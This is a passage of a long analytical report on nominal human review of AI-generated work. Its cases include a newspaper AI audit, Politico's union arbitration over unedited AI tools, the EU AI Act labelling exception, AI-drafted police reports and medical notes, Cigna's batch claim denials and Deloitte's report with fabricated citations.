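The audit by Russell and colleagues, led by researchers at the University of Maryland, is much larger, covering 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Their detector, Pangram, flagged 9% of the articles, labelling 5.2% as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Russell and colleagues report five disclosures of AI use in a sample of 100 flagged articles; in another version, they report seven in 200.

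They also checked 200 articles by hand and report that 41% of the AI-generated ones contained a fabricated claim, compared with 5% of the human-written ones. That ratio of 8.2 is uncertain because only five human-written articles had such a claim, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 20.

Some of the errors were easy to check. In a *Suncoast News* report on a commissioners' meeting, most of the quotations did not match the transcript. *The Advocate-Messenger* said in an article about its own history that it published five print editions a week, when it published two.

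If the 200 articles were typical, the whole collection would contain roughly this many with at least one fabricated or false claim:

AI-generated: 186,507 × 5.24% × 41% ≈ 4,000

Human-written: 186,507 × 90.85% × 5% ≈ 8,500

Tobitt's list has four entries for June to September 2025, none of them mainly about a local American newspaper. The comparison is rough, because the list covers only the main cases and many of the 4,000 errors would be too small to include. The researchers also downloaded most articles soon after publication, so newspapers may have corrected some later. Even so, a faulty article very rarely becomes a public scandal.

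The estimate for human-written articles depends on just five errors, so it could easily be half or double the true number. But it suggests that people produced more of the faulty articles than AI did, because they wrote many more articles.

### AI-written does not mean unread

The audit depends heavily on Pangram, and Max Spero, a co-author of the audit, is chief executive of the company that makes it. The company puts Pangram's false alarm rate on news articles at about 0.001%. The researchers tried it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. That is a hundred times the company's figure, but even at that rate, only about 190 of the roughly 17,000 articles flagged in the main collection would be false alarms.

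Pangram's verdict on a single article is less reliable. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with only 392 of 500 AI labels from Pangram. In November 2026, Pangram flagged more than 70% of a *New York Times* opinion essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert as AI-generated. Alpert denied using AI and said the essay had gone through several rounds of careful revision with the newspaper's editors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*). If he is right, Pangram was wrong about most of the essay, but if Pangram is right, the editors revised a mostly AI-written text several times.

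Similarly, the 9% figure estimates how many articles involved AI and doesn't measure how many were published without an editor reading them. Pangram flagged 74% of weather articles from one owner, Advance Publications, but an editor could have read every one. Press Gazette notes that some owners with the highest AI use disclose it for certain kinds of story. The "mixed" label may also cover articles that a reporter wrote and AI tidied up.

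The 41% figure says more about human review, but it cannot separate newspapers that made no check from those that made a poor one.

### Silent edits

Many publishers change or remove a faulty passage without telling readers. *The Telegraph* deleted the chatbot's paragraph shortly after publication and declined to comment. *Harper's Bazaar* took down its Dutch book list, corrected it and republished it without answering Heerma van Voss's question about AI. Its publisher admitted using AI only when NOS, a Dutch news organisation, asked.

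Quietly deleting a stray chatbot sentence is defensible if it misled nobody, since newspapers do not announce every typo. Quietly correcting a factual error is harder to defend, because readers may already have believed it or passed it on. Silent editing also hides failures of review. Bristol Live's readers learned of a lapse in its checking only because they saw the post before somebody deleted the last paragraph.

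The Danish newspaper *Politiken* published an AI-generated fact box with errors about an author's prizes and books. In a May 2025 correction, it told readers that its procedures always required human approval and that staff had not carried out this check properly.

Openness of this kind can make a careful publisher look worse than a careless one. The number of corrections depends on three things:

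Published corrections = errors published × share found × share announced

Suppose one newspaper publishes 20 errors, finds half of them and announces every correction, so it publishes 10 corrections. Another publishes 200 errors, finds a tenth of them and announces a quarter of those corrections, so it publishes 5. The second newspaper publishes half as many corrections even though it made ten times as many errors.

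A low error count can also mean that few errors were made. That may be true of AP's earnings stories, which had two known algorithm errors, but most of the stories went unread, so the count depended largely on complaints. If a publisher rechecks 1,000 randomly chosen articles and has to correct five, its error rate is probably low, whereas five corrections without any rechecking show only how many errors somebody noticed.

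## Can laws and contracts keep a human check in place?

In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the American political news company Politico had broken its union contract by publishing AI-written text without human oversight. Its journalists could enforce the promise of human review because it was in a binding contract, whereas a publisher that promises review only to its readers risks little more than embarrassment if it fails to do it. Even so, it took the journalists 21 months from their first complaint to get rid of the two AI products involved.

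### What Politico had agreed to

The Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024) signed a contract on behalf of Politico's journalists that runs from February 2024 to 31 January 2027. Politico can adopt new AI technology but must give 60 days' notice if the technology will "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' duties. During that time the union can ask for effects bargaining, which means negotiating over the consequences of management's decision but not the decision itself. If the two sides do not agree, Politico can go ahead with its final proposal.

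A separate sentence in the contract requires Politico and its employees to follow Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight" when they use AI to assist in newsgathering. The contract gives collecting and organising information as examples of newsgathering, but it does not define oversight. Unlike the notice rule, which can only delay a product, the oversight rule applies for as long as the product runs.

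The union also promised not to strike while the contract lasts. If it thinks Politico has broken the terms, it can take the dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision is final and binding, but the arbitrator cannot add to or change the contract.

### Two products without an editor

The first product, Live Summaries, turned live coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, and later of the vice presidential debate, into text on Politico's homepage. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025), a press release from the national union, alleges that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. Politico allegedly removed these errors without following its usual correction process.

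The editors' role is not entirely clear. MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes the tool as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. The arbitrator found that the summaries went onto the homepage without human editing, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Both accounts could be right if editors controlled the page but read the text only after it was live.

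The second product, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for policy professionals, could request a report of about 500 words on a subject, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's journalists. Staff tested it by asking what two groups they had made up, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reproduces the answer, in which the weavers were worried about data privacy and the plumbers supported a bill on untaxed tips.

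That was a trick question, but a subscriber who misremembered a real group's name could ask something similar. Another error appeared without a trick question, in a report that discussed the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*. The Supreme Court had already overturned that abortion ruling in 2022, and Politico itself had revealed the decision in advance. The product team later fixed this mistake.

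Politico said subscribers had asked for customised summaries more than any other feature, and it compared the tool to a search engine for its own reporting. An editor could have read the Live Summaries before publication if Politico had accepted a short delay. Like The Washington Post's personal podcast, the Report-Builder produced its output on request, so an editor could have checked a report only if the subscriber was willing to wait for it.

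### Was it outside the newsroom?

At the hearing in July 2025, Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, was shown some of the Report-Builder's faulty output and said he would not publish it as an article "because it's not an article". *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays Nieman Lab's account of the transcript, in which Schatz argued that the newsroom's standards should not apply to the tool. He said it sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review what it wrote.

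This argument is circular because it uses the lack of review as a reason not to require review. If the arbitrator had accepted it, any publisher could have avoided an oversight clause by giving the tool to a different department. The contract's wording also counts against Schatz, because the clause covers AI used by "POLITICO or its employees", not just by the newsroom.

Politico had a better argument about the word "newsgathering". The Report-Builder reworked articles that reporters had already written, and few people would call that gathering news. But the contract's examples include organising information, which fairly describes what the tool did. On the summaries, the arbitrator said it was "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarise and publish it, according to Mammoth Times' *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025), a post supplied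 by an AI company.

He found that both products broke the rules on notice, bargaining and oversight. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reports that he called some of the Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd". He accepted that AI wins if speed is the goal, but thought that "as used in these instances" it could not yet match people on accuracy and accountability. His judgement therefore covers only these two products, whose output nobody had edited.

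The fullest summary of his findings here comes from the side that won, but Politico's leaders did not contest it in their message to staff. They said they respected the decision and would follow through on it, according to Ponsford (2025) in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

### What the ruling left open

After months of talks over a remedy, Politico agreed in May 2026 to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. So the oversight clause did not lead Politico to assign editors to either product, and doing so would hardly have been practical for the Report-Builder.

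The complaint process was far too slow to protect readers. Even a union-wide complaint, which skips the first stage, can take 17 weeks to reach the stage of choosing an arbitrator if both sides use all the time the contract allows. The Democratic convention, by comparison, lasted four days. The agreement to close the Report-Builder came about 14 months after its launch.

Wang (2025), a law student writing for the labour blog OnLabor, describes the ruling as one of the first on whether unions can enforce AI clauses in journalism. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them, and they will be reading different contracts. It also gives little guidance on how much review is enough. Politico lost because there had been no editing, which is fairly easy to prove. If an editor had glanced at each summary for five seconds before approving it, the union would have had to argue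 that a glance is not "oversight", with no definition to rely on.

Politico could still introduce a similar tool after 60 days' notice if it arranged some oversight or used the AI for something other than newsgathering. The right to arbitration also ends with the contract, so the union will need a new agreement to keep that protection beyond January 2027.

### Stronger and weaker clauses

Other newsroom unions have won or asked for different wording. The table draws on Nieman Lab (2024) for Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and PC Mag, and for MinnPost, a non-profit newsroom in Minnesota. The *New York Times* entry comes from CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

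| Publisher | What the clause requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Human oversight of AI used in newsgathering | In force until January 2027 |
| Ziff Davis | Editorial review by people with editing responsibilities, and a label on AI-generated stories | Tentative agreement, July 2024 |
| MinnPost | A person edits and fact-checks all AI-generated content before publication | In force from January 2024 |
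| *The New York Times* | Human oversight of any use of AI | Union proposal that management rejected or altered, April 2026 |

MinnPost's clause is the strongest as written because it specifies the task and the time. An arbitrator could ask an editor which facts she had checked and when, and an editor who had only skimmed the article would struggle to answer. Ziff Davis's clause specifies who must do the review but not how thorough it must be.

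Notice clauses are easier to enforce because a publisher either gave notice by a certain date or did not. Several McClatchy unions have filed grievances alleging that the company introduced its content scaling agent without the notice their contracts require. Even if the unions win, they may gain only time to negotiate.

Byline clauses protect readers less. Politico's contract bars the company from using a journalist's name if the journalist objects. But the publisher can still run the article without the name, as the *Sacramento Bee* does, whether or not anyone has checked it properly.

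Most American journalists have no such contract. Only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by CJR. A small newsroom can unionize quickly, though. NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI* reports that all seven journalists at McClatchy's *Centre Daily Times* signed union cards within two weeks in spring 2026, after the company put their names on AI-written stories. But McClatchy's unions cannot bargain as a single group, so a rule won at one of its newspapers does not protect readers of the others.

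Unions also bargain for things other than human review. The AI article in Politico's union contract covers layoffs in detail, with retraining, preferential rehiring and ten extra weeks of severance pay, but gives human oversight one sentence. That is understandable, because the contract's main purpose is to protect employees. A union under pressure might therefore give up a review clause in return for pay or jobs.

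### The European labelling rule

Readers of European news sites have some protection that does not depend on a labor union. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has required publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Article 50(2) separately requires companies that provide AI systems to make their output detectable as AI-generated. Legislators extended the deadline for that duty to 2 December 2026 in amendments known as the AI Omnibus, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

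The labelling rule has a large exception. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, a publisher need not label the text if it has been through "human review/ editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper already answers for whatever it prints, so it easily meets the second condition, and whether it must label the text depends almost entirely on the first.

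The word "or" in the Act's phrase "human review or editorial control" could create a loophole. An editor who writes the instructions for an AI tool and can take down its articles arguably has editorial control, even if nobody reads them before publication. The European Commission has said that its guidelines on Article 50 will explain the exemptions and how publishers can demonstrate compliance. If the Commission accepts control over the system as enough, the exemption will cover much of the unread text that the rule seems meant to expose.

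Some pipelines probably fall outside the rule. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, which would exclude a simple template system like the one behind AP's earnings stories. A product review or match report may not count as a matter of public interest.

The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Its second section covers labels on deepfakes and public-interest text. The Commission has since judged the code adequate, so a publisher that signs it can cite it as evidence of compliance.

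A record of the review is the evidence that matters for the exception. A log with an editor's name and the time of approval would show that somebody took responsibility, but an editor who approved 52 articles in a day could still produce a perfect log. A record of which sources the editor opened and what she changed would be harder to fake, but would take longer to keep.

### Does the exception reward real review?

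The earlier cost model gives a rough answer. In that example, a proper check cost the publisher a net $3 an article, while a one-minute skim broke even. Suppose that a label also costs the publisher something, because some readers avoid articles marked as AI-generated. The publisher then faces these costs per article, before any fines:

| What the publisher does | Label costs $1 | Label costs $4 |
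|---|---|---|
| Skims the article and leaves off the label | $0 | $0 |
| Skips review and adds the label | $1 | $4 |
| Checks properly and leaves off the label | $3 | $3 |

Without enforcement, skimming is cheapest in both columns. The exception then rewards nominal review, and readers get neither a proper check nor a warning.

Suppose a regulator treats skimming as a breach. If a label costs $4, the publisher will switch to proper checking once the expected fine is more than $3 an article. For a site that skims 10,000 articles and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than $300,000. The Act allows much larger fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face the lower of the two. But if a label costs only $1, even a huge fine will just lead the publisher to add labels, which would warn readers but leave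 the articles unchecked.

The label is hard to interpret. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that the Act's transparency rules should in theory help people understand which content AI has touched. Under the exception, though, an article without a label may be entirely human work or AI text that an editor approved. A label should mean that nobody reviewed the text, but a careful publisher may also label its reviewed articles to be open with readers. Readers would then trust its work less than that of a rival that only skims its AI text and leaves off the label.

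### What publishers object to

Managers in the American contract talks mostly object that the technology is changing too fast. *The New York Times* already bans generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, but does not want to put that rule in a contract. A spokesperson said the company favoured safeguards while "leaving flexibility to iterate as the technology evolves". Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product officer, told CJR that promises in a contract lasting several years were unwise because it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". ProPublica's union had held a one-day strike that April, partly over AI.

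The union replies that a rule the publisher can drop at any time offers little protection, particularly when money is short. That is convincing for text written by language models. Readers need to know that a quotation is real whichever model produced it, so the rule should not become outdated when the software changes. But the managers have a point about very broad clauses. If a contract had required a person to read everything software wrote, AP could not have published its earnings stories unread. A clause could allow exceptions for systems that have passed an agreed test.

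After the ruling, Politico's leaders told staff that "we must adapt quickly" because technology companies were competing for their readers' attention. An editor does slow down a live summary, perhaps by a few minutes, and some readers will go elsewhere in that time. The argument is weaker for Politico Pro, whose subscribers pay premium rates and may act on what they read. Some of them might therefore well have waited an hour for a report that an editor had checked, and others would presumably have searched the archive themselves.

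Press freedom is the most serious objection to a law. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked, partly because it interfered with editors' work. A law that told newspapers how to edit could face a similar challenge. Article 50(4) partly avoids this problem because publishers can label AI text instead of reviewing it. But a regulator can only test a claim of review by looking at how a newsroom works, and the more detail it asks for, the closer it gets to reporters' notes and confidential sources. A union contract avoids this problem because the publisher has agreed to it.

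New York's proposed FAIR News Act would go further than Article 50(4) of the European rule, which lets publishers choose between labelling AI-generated content and having a person review it. The bill would require news organisations to do both for content that generative AI had substantially created, with the review done before publication by someone with editorial control. Requiring both makes the bill more useful to readers but easier to challenge in court. If it has not passed when the legislature's two-year term ends in December 2026, it will have to be reintroduced.

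### Who can prove that nobody checked?

Journalists are best placed to enforce a review rule because they can see whether anyone is doing the review. Politico's staff knew that no editor handled the Report-Builder's output, and they could test the tool themselves. A union can then force the company to answer questions at a hearing, as Schatz had to. But only the union can bring such a case, and it may have no members in the department that runs the tool.

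In the European Union, national authorities can demand records and impose fines, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. But a reader would have little evidence for a complaint unless an article contained a chatbot reply left in by mistake or an obviously impossible fact, so the authorities will probably depend on staff who are willing to report breaches, or on their own spot checks.

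Press councils and similar bodies mostly judge what a newspaper has published, so they do little to keep a human check in place before something goes wrong. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation, for example, applies a code that requires its members to take care not to publish inaccurate information. If a member published an article that nobody had checked and it contained invented quotations, that would be a clear failure to take care, and the regulator could require a correction. But skipping the check would break no rule on accuracy if the article happened to be accurate.

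Unions, regulators and arbitrators cannot easily deal with nominal review if an editor does open every article. Neither Politico's contract nor Article 50(4) sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and a publisher that has never measured this share has no figure to hand over. A union or regulator could ask for regular tests of the reviewers, with the results open to inspection. Publishers would probably resist, but the results would give an arbitrator firmer evidence for judging whether there was "oversight".

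## Does the same thing happen where errors cost more?

Most of the errors in the newsroom cases did limited harm, which may be part of why publishers let checking slip. Police officers, doctors, insurers and consultants also sign drafts and decisions that software has produced, and a mistake there can lead to a wrongful charge, a missed illness or an unexpected bill. If high stakes protect human review, it should be much stronger in these fields.

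### Police reports

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that writes police reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated it in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. According to EFF, Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a narrative. It does not use the video, so it leaves bracketed blanks where the officer can add what the microphone missed. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that it matches their recollection, and copies it into the department's records.

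An officer is in some ways a better reviewer than an editor because the officer was there. But the officer may also care how the report describes their conduct, and a fluent draft could fill gaps in their memory.

Axon lists "Required Human Review and Sign-Off" among the product's features. As a further safeguard, departments can have the software insert obvious errors into a draft, which the officer has to find and remove before submitting the report. An Axon representative describes this option in *Reporting Live*, an interview on the police trade site Officer.com.

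Planting an absurd sentence in a draft report would stop an officer from submitting it unread, which is more than most newsrooms can guarantee. Deleting the sentence is weaker evidence that the officer read carefully, because a person can spot it while skimming. In a subtler example from EFF, somebody who keeps saying "yeah" to show that they are listening might appear in the report as agreeing with the officer, or even confessing. An officer who had just deleted the planted sentence could easily leave that in.

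The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, doubted that officers would review drafts carefully enough to catch such errors. Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers bypass the protections against submitting unread reports at least three times.

Departments differ in whether their finished reports disclose the use of Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida puts a disclosure at the bottom of each report written with it, and when EFF asked for those reports, staff used a keyword search to find more than 3,000 from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require the disclosure and told EFF that they could not produce a list. To recheck a sample of AI-drafted reports, a supervisor there would first have to search individual activity logs to find them. When Frederick's police struggled with a similar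 request, an Axon employee exported the data for them, writing that the company itself tracked which reports used Draft One.

EFF's most important finding is that the first draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. Without the draft, nobody can tell which sentences the officer wrote, which the software wrote, or whether the officer changed anything.

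Axon replied, in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police departments had always kept only the final report. That is true of an officer's own rough drafts. But when software writes the draft, the difference between the draft and the final report is the best evidence of what the reviewer did. The Boulder Police Department in Colorado, for example, tells residents that drafts can contain mistakes but that human approval ensures accuracy, and it would need the drafts to check that claim.

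Axon seems to have wanted this evidence for its own use. Its *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme that compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the officers' edits, to make the tool more accurate. An undated Axon document says that original drafts "remain unchanged in their source systems", which suggests that at least some systems now keep them.

California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, took effect in January 2026. It requires police to disclose the use of AI, officers to sign a confirmation that they reviewed the report, and departments to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final version. Utah passed a law in 2025 that also requires a disclosure and the officer's certification but is less demanding about records. California's rule goes further than any newsroom policy described so far, because a defence lawyer could in principle compare the first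 draft with the final report and question the officer about a sentence in court.

Prosecutors can also refuse the reports. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any narrative produced with AI assistance, as EFF noted in its review of 2025. Prosecutors have to rely on these reports in court, so they have more reason than most readers to insist on accuracy.

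EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, and its evidence concerns missing records, not false statements that officers let through. Some officers may review their drafts thoroughly. No public data shows what share of errors officers catch, so nobody can say whether the review is nominal, and until recently the product made it very hard to find out.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Researchers have measured the catch rate in medicine. More than 100 American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, and a doctor or nurse is supposed to check each draft before sending it. In the planted-error test mentioned earlier, researchers from the hospital group MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory simulated this work. They gave 20 primary care doctors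 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to edit the replies as needed. Four of the drafts contained significant errors.

One reply misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed that error.

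In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and one corrected all four. The drafts were short texts about the doctors' own subject. Despite the missed errors, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

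Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the message but left the mistake in. A log would record those doctors as active reviewers. Counting edits is therefore an unreliable way to judge review, whether in a hospital or in the police records that California now requires.

Errors were present in 22% of the drafts, so their rarity does not explain the result. Doctors might do worse in a clinic where only one draft in a hundred had a serious error. The researchers suggested automation complacency as one cause, since most drafts were fine. But the experiment was small and used invented patients. Every doctor also worked from AI drafts, so it does not show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing their own replies.

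The evidence from real clinics is more encouraging, as many doctors there were evidently not approving whatever the software offered. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reviewed 35 studies and found that in real pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used.

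But checking thoroughly takes up time that the drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a large study of a patient portal in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts gave doctors more editing to do. The New York system also generated drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to look through. A health system that bought the tool to save time therefore has a reason to want lighter editing, as a publisher does.

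### Do doctors read the notes they sign?

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the clinical notes, which doctors then sign. Errors are more serious here because the notes are part of the medical record. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models look for errors in the resulting 565 notes. Of these notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

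The 31.3% is the share of drafts with an error before a doctor has seen them, not the share of signed notes. When Fox and colleagues varied what counted as an error, the share of faulty notes ranged from 28% to 97%. Some of the errors were invented patient identities and dates, which a hospital's system would often fill in correctly. Without those, the rate was 24.8%.

Doctors change AI-drafted notes fairly little in practice. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, they altered a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Doctors may still have read the unchanged notes, because if about two-thirds of drafts are sound, a careful doctor would leave many of them alone. The differences between doctors are more suspicious. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%, although some of that gap reflects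 their specialties and writing habits.

British family doctors also vary in how much they correct. In a survey of 141 who used AI scribes, reported in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

Careful review can greatly reduce errors in medical notes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words, which look odd on the page, but omissions are harder to spot. A 2026 study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that clinicians caught about half of the omissions in a text even with the source document beside them. A doctor who signs a note at the end of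 a long day usually has only memory to compare it with.

### Cigna's denials

The American health insurer Cigna used much older technology. Its system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. PxDx is rule-based software that doesn't generate text or invent facts, so it is closer to AP's templates than to a chatbot. Cigna (2025) denied in a court filing that PxDx was an "algorithm".

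The case belongs here because of the signature. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer has to review a claim before the company can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, another news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They based this on internal company documents. The whole two months of review would have taken:

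300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor and appealed. Cigna rejected the appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

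Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) presented PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for common procedures. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company said the process covered about 50 low-cost services, paid correctly coded claims automatically, and sent the others to a doctor for individual review, at most 50 at a time. Cigna also stressed that patients had already received the care. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, it said most of them paid nothing extra even after a denial.

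Both sides describe batches of up to 50 claims but disagree about what the doctor did with them. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures in its spreadsheet, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file.

A list of codes cannot take account of a patient's circumstances, which is presumably why the rules call for a doctor. Cigna could have made a better case for reviewing the list instead of each claim by arguing that the list is fixed, so doctors could check it once, as AP's editors checked a template. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more doctors.

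The economics are also worse than in publishing. A full review of a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay such claims without looking. PxDx made it cheap to refuse them without looking. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Suppose it wrongly denies 100 claims for a $350 test, and everyone who appeals wins:

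Saved by the wrongful denials = 95 × $350 = $33,250

An error here saves money for Cigna or for the employer whose plan it runs, whereas in the earlier cost model an error costs a publisher at least a little. A careful check would remove the saving. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test after acknowledging that this would "create a negative customer experience."

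### What the Cigna lawsuit has settled

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because doctors used the system. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

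This ruling rejects nominal review much more clearly than the Politico arbitration did, because in that case no editor had touched the text. But at this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had acted as alleged.

He also dismissed much of the case. None of the patients had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six could not challenge PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They still had to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and trial was set for November 2027, more than four years after they sued. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

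The lawsuit has already forced Cigna to hand over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and let lawyers question its staff under oath. Readers of CNET and the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained nothing comparable.

### Consultants and programmers

The consulting firm Deloitte had a problem much more like the newspapers'. In 2025 it charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the report, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited work that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague of his on a subject outside her field. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

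In October 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used a language model for part of the work. It accepted that some references were wrong and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but clients pay firms like Deloitte largely so they can rely on the conclusions without redoing the research. Anyone at Deloitte or the department who had looked up the references would have found the problem, just as two quick searches would probably have exposed the *Sun-Times* reading list.

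Programmers have openly begun to give up item-by-item review. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% among very experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many of them were probably still supervising it, but in a different way. This is less risky for programmers than for editors because programmers can run automatic tests on the code, although tests find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

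### Did higher stakes preserve the check?

Where the stakes were higher, the duty to check survived much better than the checking itself. Officers must sign their reports, doctors must sign their notes, and Cigna promised in its plans that a medical director would make the decision. Few publishers have rules that strict. Yet the doctors in the simulation missed two-thirds of the errors, and Cigna's doctors apparently spent about a second on each denial.

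| Setting | Who signs | What records show about the review | How an injured person might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | An editor, often unnamed | Usually nothing public | By reading the article |
| Police reports | The officer | A signed statement and, in California, the first draft | By reading the report during a criminal case |
| Medical notes and messages | The doctor | In some systems, how much the doctor changed | By reading the record, or by getting worse |
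| Cigna denials | A medical director | The number of denials each doctor signed | From a denial letter |
| Deloitte's report | The firm | Nothing public | Usually through an outside expert |

Volume had the same effect at Cigna as in a newsroom. No doctor could have studied 60,000 files in a month, just as no reporter could have researched 52 varied articles in a day. But for doctors who answer patients, the number of patients limits the number of messages, which may be one reason so many of them ignored the drafts and wrote their own replies. Rare errors are probably a problem in every field, but the patient-message experiment shows that reviewers can miss many errors even when they are common.

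A professional licence ought to help because, unlike a byline such as "editorial team", it gives one named person a strong reason to be careful. A doctor can lose it for negligence. But a licence also makes the signature valuable in itself. Cigna used doctors rather than clerks because the rules required a doctor's decision, and a doctor's signature looked like one whether or not the doctor had read the file.

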